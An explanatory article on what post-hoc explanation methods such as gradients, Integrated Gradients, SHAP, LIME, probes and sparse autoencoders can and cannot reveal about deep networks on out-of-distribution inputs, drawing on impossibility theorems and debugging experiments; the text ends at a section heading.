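# What explanation methods can and cannot tell a practitioner about how a deep network behaves on outliers

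## Outliers and the main kinds of explanation

A deep network is a layered mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label. Training adjusts the numbers in many small steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples. An outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, is unlike those examples, while an in-distribution input is of the same kind. Most networks eventually receive outliers, because hospitals buy new scanners, roads differ from city to city, and people type unexpected things. Practitioners then want to know how the network fails on such inputs and whether it is safe to use.

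Most explanation methods produce post-hoc explanations, which describe how a trained model behaves without changing the model. Some of these methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Others describe the network's internal representations, which are the numbers passed from one layer to the next.

The idea of an outlier is older than deep learning and has never been exact. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1969 definition of samples that "deviate markedly" from the rest, and notes that applying this definition requires choosing a measure of distance and a threshold. The choice of measure matters because two pictures can be close pixel by pixel but far apart in the values a network computes from them.

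### What a test score covers

Developers usually judge a trained network by a test score. They keep a random part of the examples out of training and then count how often the network labels that part correctly. How far the score reaches depends on what training does, which is to minimise the empirical risk, the average error on the n examples at hand:

empirical risk of f = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

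Here f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. A user cares about the true risk, which is the expected loss over all the inputs the network will receive. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the empirical risk approaches the true risk as examples accumulate, provided future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. The sum above has no term for an input from a different distribution, so training determines the network's behaviour there only indirectly, through the fit to the examples.

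D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the test score as a guarantee of average performance on future data of the same kind as the training data. Two networks can perform equally well on such data and still behave differently on other data. The cause is underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different networks with about the same test score.

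A small epidemic model shows the mechanism. Its two parameters are the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 days and a β of 0.35 with a D of 10 days both give 0.25 per day, and both fit the early curve. But pairs that agree on the early curve can predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart, and which pair the fitting procedure finds depends on where it started.

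Image classifiers have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on corrupted ones.

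The team also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between networks on these photographs than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had nearly the same calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

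Underspecification differs from a better-known failure, in which a network learns a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A network that does as well as possible on such data has to use the ink, whatever its seed. In an underspecified problem, the data do not determine whether the network uses a shortcut, so that may depend on the seed.

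A good score on one set of outliers does not establish how a network will behave on others. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a network can do well on unfamiliar data by accident and still fail unexpectedly later. For medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cautions that if two seeds of one model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two models may mean little. Seeds also matter for explanations, because each explanation describes one trained network. After retraining with a new seed, the old explanation may no longer fit, even if the test score hardly changes.

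### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Tamang and colleagues illustrate its two main kinds with a classifier for cats and dogs whose training pictures show dogs sitting in front of grass. A picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift, because the input looks different but "dog" is still the right answer. If the classifier receives a picture of a fox, the shift is semantic, because the input belongs to a class absent from training and neither "cat" nor "dog" is right.

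Covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of the input X, but not P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the input. Semantic shift changes P(Y|X). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, require P(X) to stay the same under semantic shift, whereas Tamang and colleagues allow it to change too. The looser definition fits practice better, since a new kind of object usually looks different from the old ones, and Wang and colleagues themselves give an example of a common benchmark that mixes the two shifts.

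The two shifts call for different behaviour. A good classifier should label the dog in the raincoat correctly but decline to label the fox. A system that rejects every unfamiliar-looking picture would also reject many that the network handles well.

Making models larger has not solved this problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still lists distribution shift as a source of unacceptable errors.

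### Why confidence can stay high

A network trained to tell dogs from cats can report high confidence on a fox. The usual confidence figure comes from the softmax, a formula that converts the network's raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" become 73% and 27%, while scores of 20 and 10 become 99.995% and 0.005%. The percentages depend only on the gap between the scores, and because "dog" and "cat" must add up to 100%, nothing is left for "neither".

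A high figure therefore means that one known class scores far above the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates two uncertainties that are easy to confuse when reading this figure, namely uncertainty about which known label fits and uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A cat-dog classifier needs only features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane has a feature that counts strongly towards one of the two, the classifier can label it with great confidence, however little it resembles an animal. Confidence can also be low on an input from the training distribution, for example when a photograph shows two objects and the network splits its confidence between them.

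*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence can approach 1 far from the training data in a large class of networks, those whose units apply the ReLU function. This function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every class score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays inside a single region, where each class score follows a straight line in α. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the gaps between the scores grow without limit for almost every x, and the softmax confidence of the leading class tends to 1. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way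 to soften confidence, only makes confidence approach 1 at larger values of α.

As Hein and colleagues note, the theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. It also covers only one kind of network. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give all classes nearly equal confidence far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially constructed extra class can also keep ReLU networks from becoming arbitrarily confident far from the training data.

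### Attribution: scores for parts of the input

An attribution gives each input feature a score meant to show how much that feature contributed to the output. It is computed from a trained model, one input and one output of interest, such as the score for "dog". For a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and the scores drawn over the picture form an attribution map, or saliency map.

The simplest version is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. The gradient can be zero even for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

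Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images it is often a black picture. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For feature i of a network F:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the fraction in square brackets is the gradient at the corresponding point on the path between them. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attribution equals the whole change in the output. This equality follows from completeness, the property that, under mild conditions, the attributions of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, programs approximate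 the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the credit differently. SHAP starts from the model's average output, the best guess when none of the input's features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in expected output. Because that change can depend on which features are already known, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The resulting scores are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint payoff, and they again sum to the difference between the actual output and the average. Exact calculation usually takes too long, so programs estimate the scores from samples.

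Two sound rules can divide the same credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Its output rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Another rule changes the numbers one at a time and averages over the possible orders. It gives each number half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

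*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For a photograph, LIME greys out random sets of patches, each made of similar neighbouring pixels, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The explanation is a short list of patches with their weights. For a medical record, it might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against. The weighted sum only approximates the model, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that it can produce any real number, even when the quantity it approximates is a probability.

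All these scores belong to one input, and what they imply about any other input is a separate matter.

### Looking inside the network

For each input, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. The space of all such lists is the latent space. Several kinds of explanation method work in this space and give results in terms of human concepts or learned features, whereas attribution gives them in terms of pixels.

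A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property from a network's activations. To build one for stripes, an analyst runs pictures with and without stripes through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Given a new input's activations, the probe returns a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Analysts use probes to test whether a property can be read from a given layer.

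Information that can be read from a network's activations need not affect its output, and concept activation methods measure whether it does. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces one such method, TCAV. The analyst fits the same kind of linear probe and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the direction of "striped" in latent space. A derivative then gives the change in the "zebra" score when the activations move slightly in that direction. A TCAV score of 0.8 would mean that this small move raises the zebra score for 80% of the zebra pictures, so the score describes how a chosen concept affects a whole class. Since even a random set of pictures defines some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures for contrast, and keep only concepts whose scores differ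 consistently from 0.5.

Both methods need someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find candidate concepts without this. It is a second, smaller network that an analyst trains on the activations of the first. Its encoder E turns an activation vector a into a list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds an approximation of a from that list. Training minimises the squared difference between a and D(E(a)). To keep the list sparse, the analyst either adds a penalty on the total size of the feature values or uses a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Analysts hope that each nonzero feature stands for one recognisable thing.

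The features come without names. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) label each feature by collecting the 25 training images that activate it most strongly and having a vision-language model describe what the images share. For a new input, the SAE then gives a short list of active features with their labels. A practitioner can read from this list what the layer represents for that input, in terms of features the SAE learned during training.

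Feature visualisation needs no particular input. The analyst picks a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction in latent space, starts from a random image, and uses an optimiser to change the pixels step by step to increase the activation. The result is a synthetic image of the pattern that most activates the chosen part, sometimes a recognisable texture or animal.

Training-example ranking takes a model, its training set and one prediction, and orders the training examples by their estimated influence on that prediction. Measuring the influence directly would require removing an example, retraining the model and comparing the results. This is impractical for large networks, so the methods used in practice estimate the effect. A developer can use the ranking to look for mislabelled or misleading examples that contributed to an error.

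### Three questions for the practitioner

Someone who deploys a network and worries about outliers has three questions:

- Is this input unusual?
- Why did the model respond to it as it did?
- What will the model do on inputs that nobody has tried?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A detector might flag the fox as unusual without giving any reason for the label "dog". An attribution map might mark the ears and muzzle as the cause of the label without showing that the animal is new to the network. Neither shows what the network will do with a badger. An unusual input may still get the right label, as with the dog in the raincoat.

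Ribeiro and colleagues made a related distinction in 2016 between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They proposed to support trust in a model by explaining a well-chosen set of its predictions. They also acknowledged that this is difficult because an explanation that fits the model's behaviour near one input may not fit it elsewhere.

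The questions also have different standards of success. The standard for explaining why the model responded as it did is faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches the model's computation. The standard for untried inputs is a safety guarantee, which is either a justified claim about every input in a stated set or a bound on the probability of failure under stated conditions. Detection of unusual inputs has the most settled measures, AUROC and FPR95, which are both easy to calculate by hand.

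Suppose a detector scores how unusual each input is. Twenty normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five outliers score 5.5, 15.5, 30, 30 and 30. AUROC is the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal input. The outlier scores higher in 5 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 80 of the 20 × 5 = 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. Here, a threshold just above 19 accepts 19 of the 20 normal inputs. Two of the five outliers score below it, so FPR95 is 40%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, notes that AUROC does not depend on a threshold, whereas FPR95 describes performance at one. The two can disagree sharply. If all five outliers had scored 16.5, each would score above 16 normal inputs and the AUROC would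 again be 80%, but every outlier would pass as normal and FPR95 would be 100%.

Neither measure accounts for how rare outliers are. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are outliers, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% catches 60 of them at the FPR95 threshold and raises 4,995 false alarms.

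## What an attribution score implies about other inputs

An attribution accounts for one output on one input, but people often use it to predict outputs on other inputs. A lender who sees a high score for income may conclude that a higher income would raise the predicted chance of repayment. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues read a Shapley value close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot support either inference without further knowledge of the model.

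### One score, several behaviours

The problem already appears in models with a single input variable. Take a baseline of 0, an input of x = 1 and three models, where relu is the ReLU function:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5)

h(x) = 4·relu(x) − 8·relu(x − 0.5)

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The output of g rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 1 at x = 1, so g receives the same attribution as f.

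| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution at 1 | Slope at 1 | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| h | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Both f and g have an attribution of 1, but more x means more output only for f. The attribution of 0 for h does not mean that x is unimportant, because h is the most sensitive of the three to changes in x near x = 1.

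Conversely, two models can behave identically around an input but receive attributions with opposite signs because they differ at the baseline. The model k(x) = x + 10·relu(0.5 − x) agrees with f at every x from 0.5 upwards, but its output at 0 is 5, so its attribution at x = 1 is 1 − 5 = −4.

These attributions are all correct, because the output of g does rise by 1 between the baseline and the input. But that difference doesn't describe how g behaves near the input or beyond it.

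### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. The baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case completeness uses the model's average output over that distribution. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

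The theorem treats the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Fix an input x, a feature j and a distance δ. The user wants to choose between two possible behaviours of the model when feature j moves by up to δ and the other features stay put. Under the null hypothesis, for example, the output rises with the feature, and under the alternative it falls. A test is any rule that takes the attributions at x and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure its quality:

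- Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, that the test does not reject it.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the alternative, that the test rejects the null hypothesis.

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both. A rule that always rejects has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Any rule that ignores the model gets a total of 1, and the theorem shows that no test can do better if all it uses is a complete and linear attribution:

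specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The result requires two assumptions. First, feature j must vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must give some weight to values more than δ away. A black reference image usually meets the baseline condition, as does a training set with a single example outside the neighbourhood. Second, the model class must contain functions that match either behaviour near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for any piecewise linear behaviour.

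The proof uses models whose output depends on feature j alone. Linearity reduces the attribution of j to that of a one-variable function, and completeness makes this attribution equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. That average depends partly on what the function does outside the neighbourhood of x. As in the one-variable examples, one can therefore change the function there to give the attribution any chosen value, without changing the function near x.

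A model that rises near x and one that falls near x can be modified to have the same attributions while still rising and falling there. The test then receives the same input for both models, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability t. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − t and its sensitivity at most t, so their sum is at most 1.

### Trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Training might never produce models like the two in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure in the data or the learning algorithm could make attributions more useful in practice, and they examine average cases in two ways.

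One example uses very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With n = 2 and an input of x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 0.5. If x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75 over the baseline distribution, the attribution is (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 4. For every a between 0.5 and 4, the output rises with x at x = 1 while the attribution is negative, and about 31% of draws fall in this range. The sign of the attribution is misleading here even though these models are too simple to satisfy the theorem's second assumption.

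The other is an experiment on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone, and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, the team trained ten networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test inputs. To find out how a network behaved, they made 20 copies of an input, changing only one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. These gave the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increases the output compared with lowering it, and whether moving the feature changes the output unusually strongly. The first question matters for recourse, the search for a change that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and the second for spotting spurious cues.

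Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The choice of baseline affected the results for Integrated Gradients, but nothing available in advance indicated which baseline to use. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) depend only on the model's behavior near the input, and they sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the image data, all the methods were close to random guessing.

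The image result is harder to interpret because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten sampled pixels per image, whereas people usually look at whole regions of an attribution map. Near-random answers about single pixels do not show that a bright region is equally uninformative. This problem does not arise with the tabular data, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients did poorly on small, mostly accurate networks.

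### How far the theorem reaches

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that in a small enough neighbourhood the gradient reliably separates features that affect the output from features that do not, because a differentiable function is nearly linear there. But the size of that neighbourhood depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient at a single point. For example, 0.001·sin(5000x) and 5x both have a slope of 5 at x = 0, but the first function never moves more than 0.001 away from zero.

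*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative. The definition starts with a class of functions that the model might belong to, keeps those that give the observed prediction, and then narrows these to the ones that would also receive the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this narrowing lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels. Gradients fail this test for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, because a function can match the required slope in a tiny region around the explained input and do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP also fails when the class contains decision trees of unlimited depth.

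Both become informative when the class is smaller. For SHAP, a limit on the depth of the trees is enough. For gradients, it is enough to limit both the size of the slope and how quickly the slope can change. In one dimension, if the slope changes by at most β per unit of x, then

f(x + t) = f(x) + t·f′(x), give or take βt²/2

With a slope of 1 and β = 0.5, moving by 0.2 changes the output by 0.2 ± 0.01. Moving by 4 changes it by 4 ± 4, so the output may not rise at all. Even under this favourable assumption, predictions are much weaker for distant outliers than for inputs close to the explained one. ReLU networks do not generally satisfy the assumption, because their slope can jump where two linear regions meet.

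Günther and colleagues also show that, if the model's slopes have a known limit, a gradient becomes informative when it comes with a guarantee that it varies slowly within a stated radius. Someone has to establish that guarantee separately. "Informative" is also a weak standard, because any reduction in complexity counts, and they do not yet have a way to measure how much a user learns.

One objection to this work is that a local explanation should give the reasons for one decision and was never meant to help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods compute their scores by probing the model at other inputs, so the scores and the model's behaviour at those inputs constrain each other. The objection still has some force when the question is why the model responded as it did. Integrated Gradients correctly divides up the difference between the output and the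 baseline output, and the theorem does not contradict this. But anyone who accepts the objection gives up using the score to predict what the model will do on a new input.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a similar position in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. In their view, a score has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, the path and the way of altering inputs, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Reporting them would clarify what a score measures, but it would not make the score apply to other inputs.

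Methods outside the theorem have limits too. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that in general no single attribution method can both point to useful changes and remain stable under small changes to the input. Suppose a model approves applicants whose score is below −1 or above 1. An applicant at −0.01 should lower their score, and one at 0.01 should raise it. An attribution that varies smoothly between them must be zero at some point, where it recommends no change. Their counterexamples include LIME and SmoothGrad, two of the methods that did better on tabular data.

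### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on the inputs it concerns. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ, a user can sample n values of the feature at random, run the model on each and check whether the output ever moves by more than ε. This works if the model's output cannot change faster than some known rate L, because a noticeable change then has to occupy a stretch of values wide enough for random samples to hit. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

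1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each sample has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five samples give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Imposing the same limit L would not help complete and linear attributions, since the theorem still holds for models that obey it.

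In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) apply direct querying to loan decisions. For each feature, they list the changes a person could make and run the model on each changed input. The feature's score is the share of those changes that would lead to approval. They compare these scores with the usual practice of listing the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores.

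On a dataset of home equity loans, a logistic regression model refused credit to 56.1% of people. Of those refused, 41.0% could have gained approval by changing one feature. LIME's lists included at least one such feature for only 7.3% of them and SHAP's for 22.7%. The lists often left these features out because an attribution does not measure whether a person can change a feature, or whether a possible change is large enough to reverse the decision. The theorem does not explain this result, because logistic regression is simple enough for attributions to recover its weights.

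Cheon and colleagues found behaviour much like that of g using a more complex model and another dataset. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again anywhere below about 50%. A single score for credit use could not convey these reversals.

Querying a model shows what it does only in the region the user thought to sample, so it misses kinds of outliers the user did not anticipate.

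### Explanations that rest on unfamiliar inputs

Many attribution methods delete or replace features and measure how the output changes. LIME greys out patches of a photograph, and the usual form of SHAP combines some features of the input with values taken from other examples. The altered inputs are often unlike anything in the training data, and the explanation of an ordinary input then depends partly on how the model behaves on outliers.

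A small example shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree in the data, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, equally often. A model outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Write a for its output on (0, 1) and b for its output on (1, 0), two combinations that never occur. The SHAP scores for the input (1, 1) are

first feature: (1 + b − a)/4

second feature: (1 + a − b)/4

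The second feature gets all the credit if a = 1 and b = 0, and the first gets it all if a = 0 and b = 1. The two models agree on every real input, and the data give training no reason to prefer either. SHAP detects a real difference between the models, but they differ only on inputs that do not exist in the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues more broadly that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that a version of SHAP designed to respect the correlations does not help when the features have equal effects.

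Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine the problem in text classifiers. They object that an explanation based on such unusual inputs doesn't show what people expect it to show, which is what the model learned from its data. Earlier critics had objected instead that when confidence drops after a deletion, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues are not convinced, because for one particular trained model there is no ambiguity that replacing the words changed the output.

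One example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a method replaces the word with a placeholder and measures the change in output. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which never appeared in the sentiment training. That output depends largely on the random seed and the settings the developer chose, so the explanation does too.

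Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words, using two language models (BERT and RoBERTa) and two text datasets. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of words by each method and compared accuracy, taking a larger drop as a sign that the input was less familiar to the model. Accuracy fell least when they hid words from the model's attention mechanism or replaced them with a placeholder. Averaging predictions over plausible substitute words regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, so natural-looking replacements did not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

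The remedy, Counterfactual Training, is to train the model on altered inputs too. Each batch includes a second copy of every text with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

Scores for the quality of explanations, however, often got worse. One common measure is how far confidence drops when the words a method marked as important are removed. For explanations found by random search, the drop was smaller on every dataset after the new training, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues infer that part of the earlier success came from unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to find deletions that push confidence to an extreme. They add that the new training may not remove all influence of the seed. And because it changes how the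 model is trained, it cannot help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, adjust the attribution calculation to account for altered images that fall outside the training distribution, without changing the model. A separate detector gives each altered image an inlier score between 0 and 1, which estimates how well the image fits the training distribution. The method multiplies the model's class probability by this score before building the attribution map, so a probability of 0.9 on an image with an inlier score of 0.2 counts as 0.18. Qiu and colleagues report better explanations from LIME and two similar methods. The correction can only be as good as the detector's ability to recognise outliers.

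Practitioners often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can go wrong. It constructs a model, with data lying on a ring, in which one feature has a SHAP score of zero at every real data point although the output clearly depends on it. The score is zero because the model's outputs off the ring cancel the feature's effect in the calculation. The paper's solution is to use more unfamiliar inputs rather than fewer. It shuffles each column of the data table independently, which produces every kind of combination of feature values, and computes the SHAP scores on the shuffled table. The paper proves that a small average then does justify discarding the feature. The proof covers combinations of values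 that each occur somewhere in the data, but not values outside the data's range.

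## Comparing explanations of faulty and normal models

The impossibility theorem leaves open how well explanations reveal the faults that trained networks have in practice. Researchers can test this by building a network with a defect they chose, training a normal network for comparison, and checking whether the explanations of the two differ. Because they chose the defect, they know what a good explanation should show.

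The main experiments of this kind appeared between 2020 and 2022 and tested image classifiers that are now old. Most were convolutional networks, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which pass small filters across a picture. Later work has applied parts of their design to audio, text and large language models.

### Faults in the data, the model and the input

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort bugs by where they enter. Data contamination is a defect in the training images or their labels, model contamination is damage to the network's parameters, and test-time contamination is a defect in the input, a category that includes outliers. They planted bugs of each kind and tested more than a dozen attribution methods on them.

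Most of the data tests used a small convolutional network that distinguished birds from dogs with 94% accuracy. To add a spurious cue, the team put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. After training on these pictures, the network distinguished skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy even with no animals in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds.

A good attribution map for this network should highlight the background. The team compared each map with an ideal one that put all the weight there, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Thirteen of the fifteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, the other two scored below 0.08, and a map of random noise scored almost exactly zero. Most methods therefore showed the background cue even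 by this strict comparison. All fifteen scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient target, but that target is partly circular because it weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background.

Wrong labels were harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the maps for mislabelled training images with those from a network that had learned the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the error. Training-example ranking looked more promising in a small trial with 50 examples, where a developer would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set. The researchers caution that this needs much more testing.

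The test for model contamination resets the layers of VGG-16 to random values one after another, starting from the output end. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive values back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were reset, as did several related methods. Such a map can look sharp and convincing while containing almost no information about those layers.

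### A sensible-looking map for an outlier

The test closest to this subject used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. The team computed attribution maps for the same images from four networks, one trained on clothing, one on handwritten digits, one on birds and dogs, and one on ImageNet. For the digit network, a shirt is an outlier with no correct label. If attribution maps helped people spot outliers, that network's map of the shirt should look wrong.

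Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using SSIM, which measures how alike they look, and rank correlation, which compares their pixel rankings. Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The averages below compare the digit network's maps with the clothing network's over 190 garments.

| Method | Visual similarity (SSIM) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
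| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

With the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the digit and clothing networks produced maps that looked fairly similar, although their pixel rankings had nothing in common. Someone who saw only the digit network's map could easily take it for a reasonable explanation of a shirt. Discovering the difference in rankings requires a network trained on clothing, and a practitioner who had one would have little reason to use the digit network. The comparison also lacks a baseline. Two clothing networks trained with different seeds might also rank the pixels differently, so the low correlation cannot be attributed to the outlier alone.

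### People relied on the predicted labels

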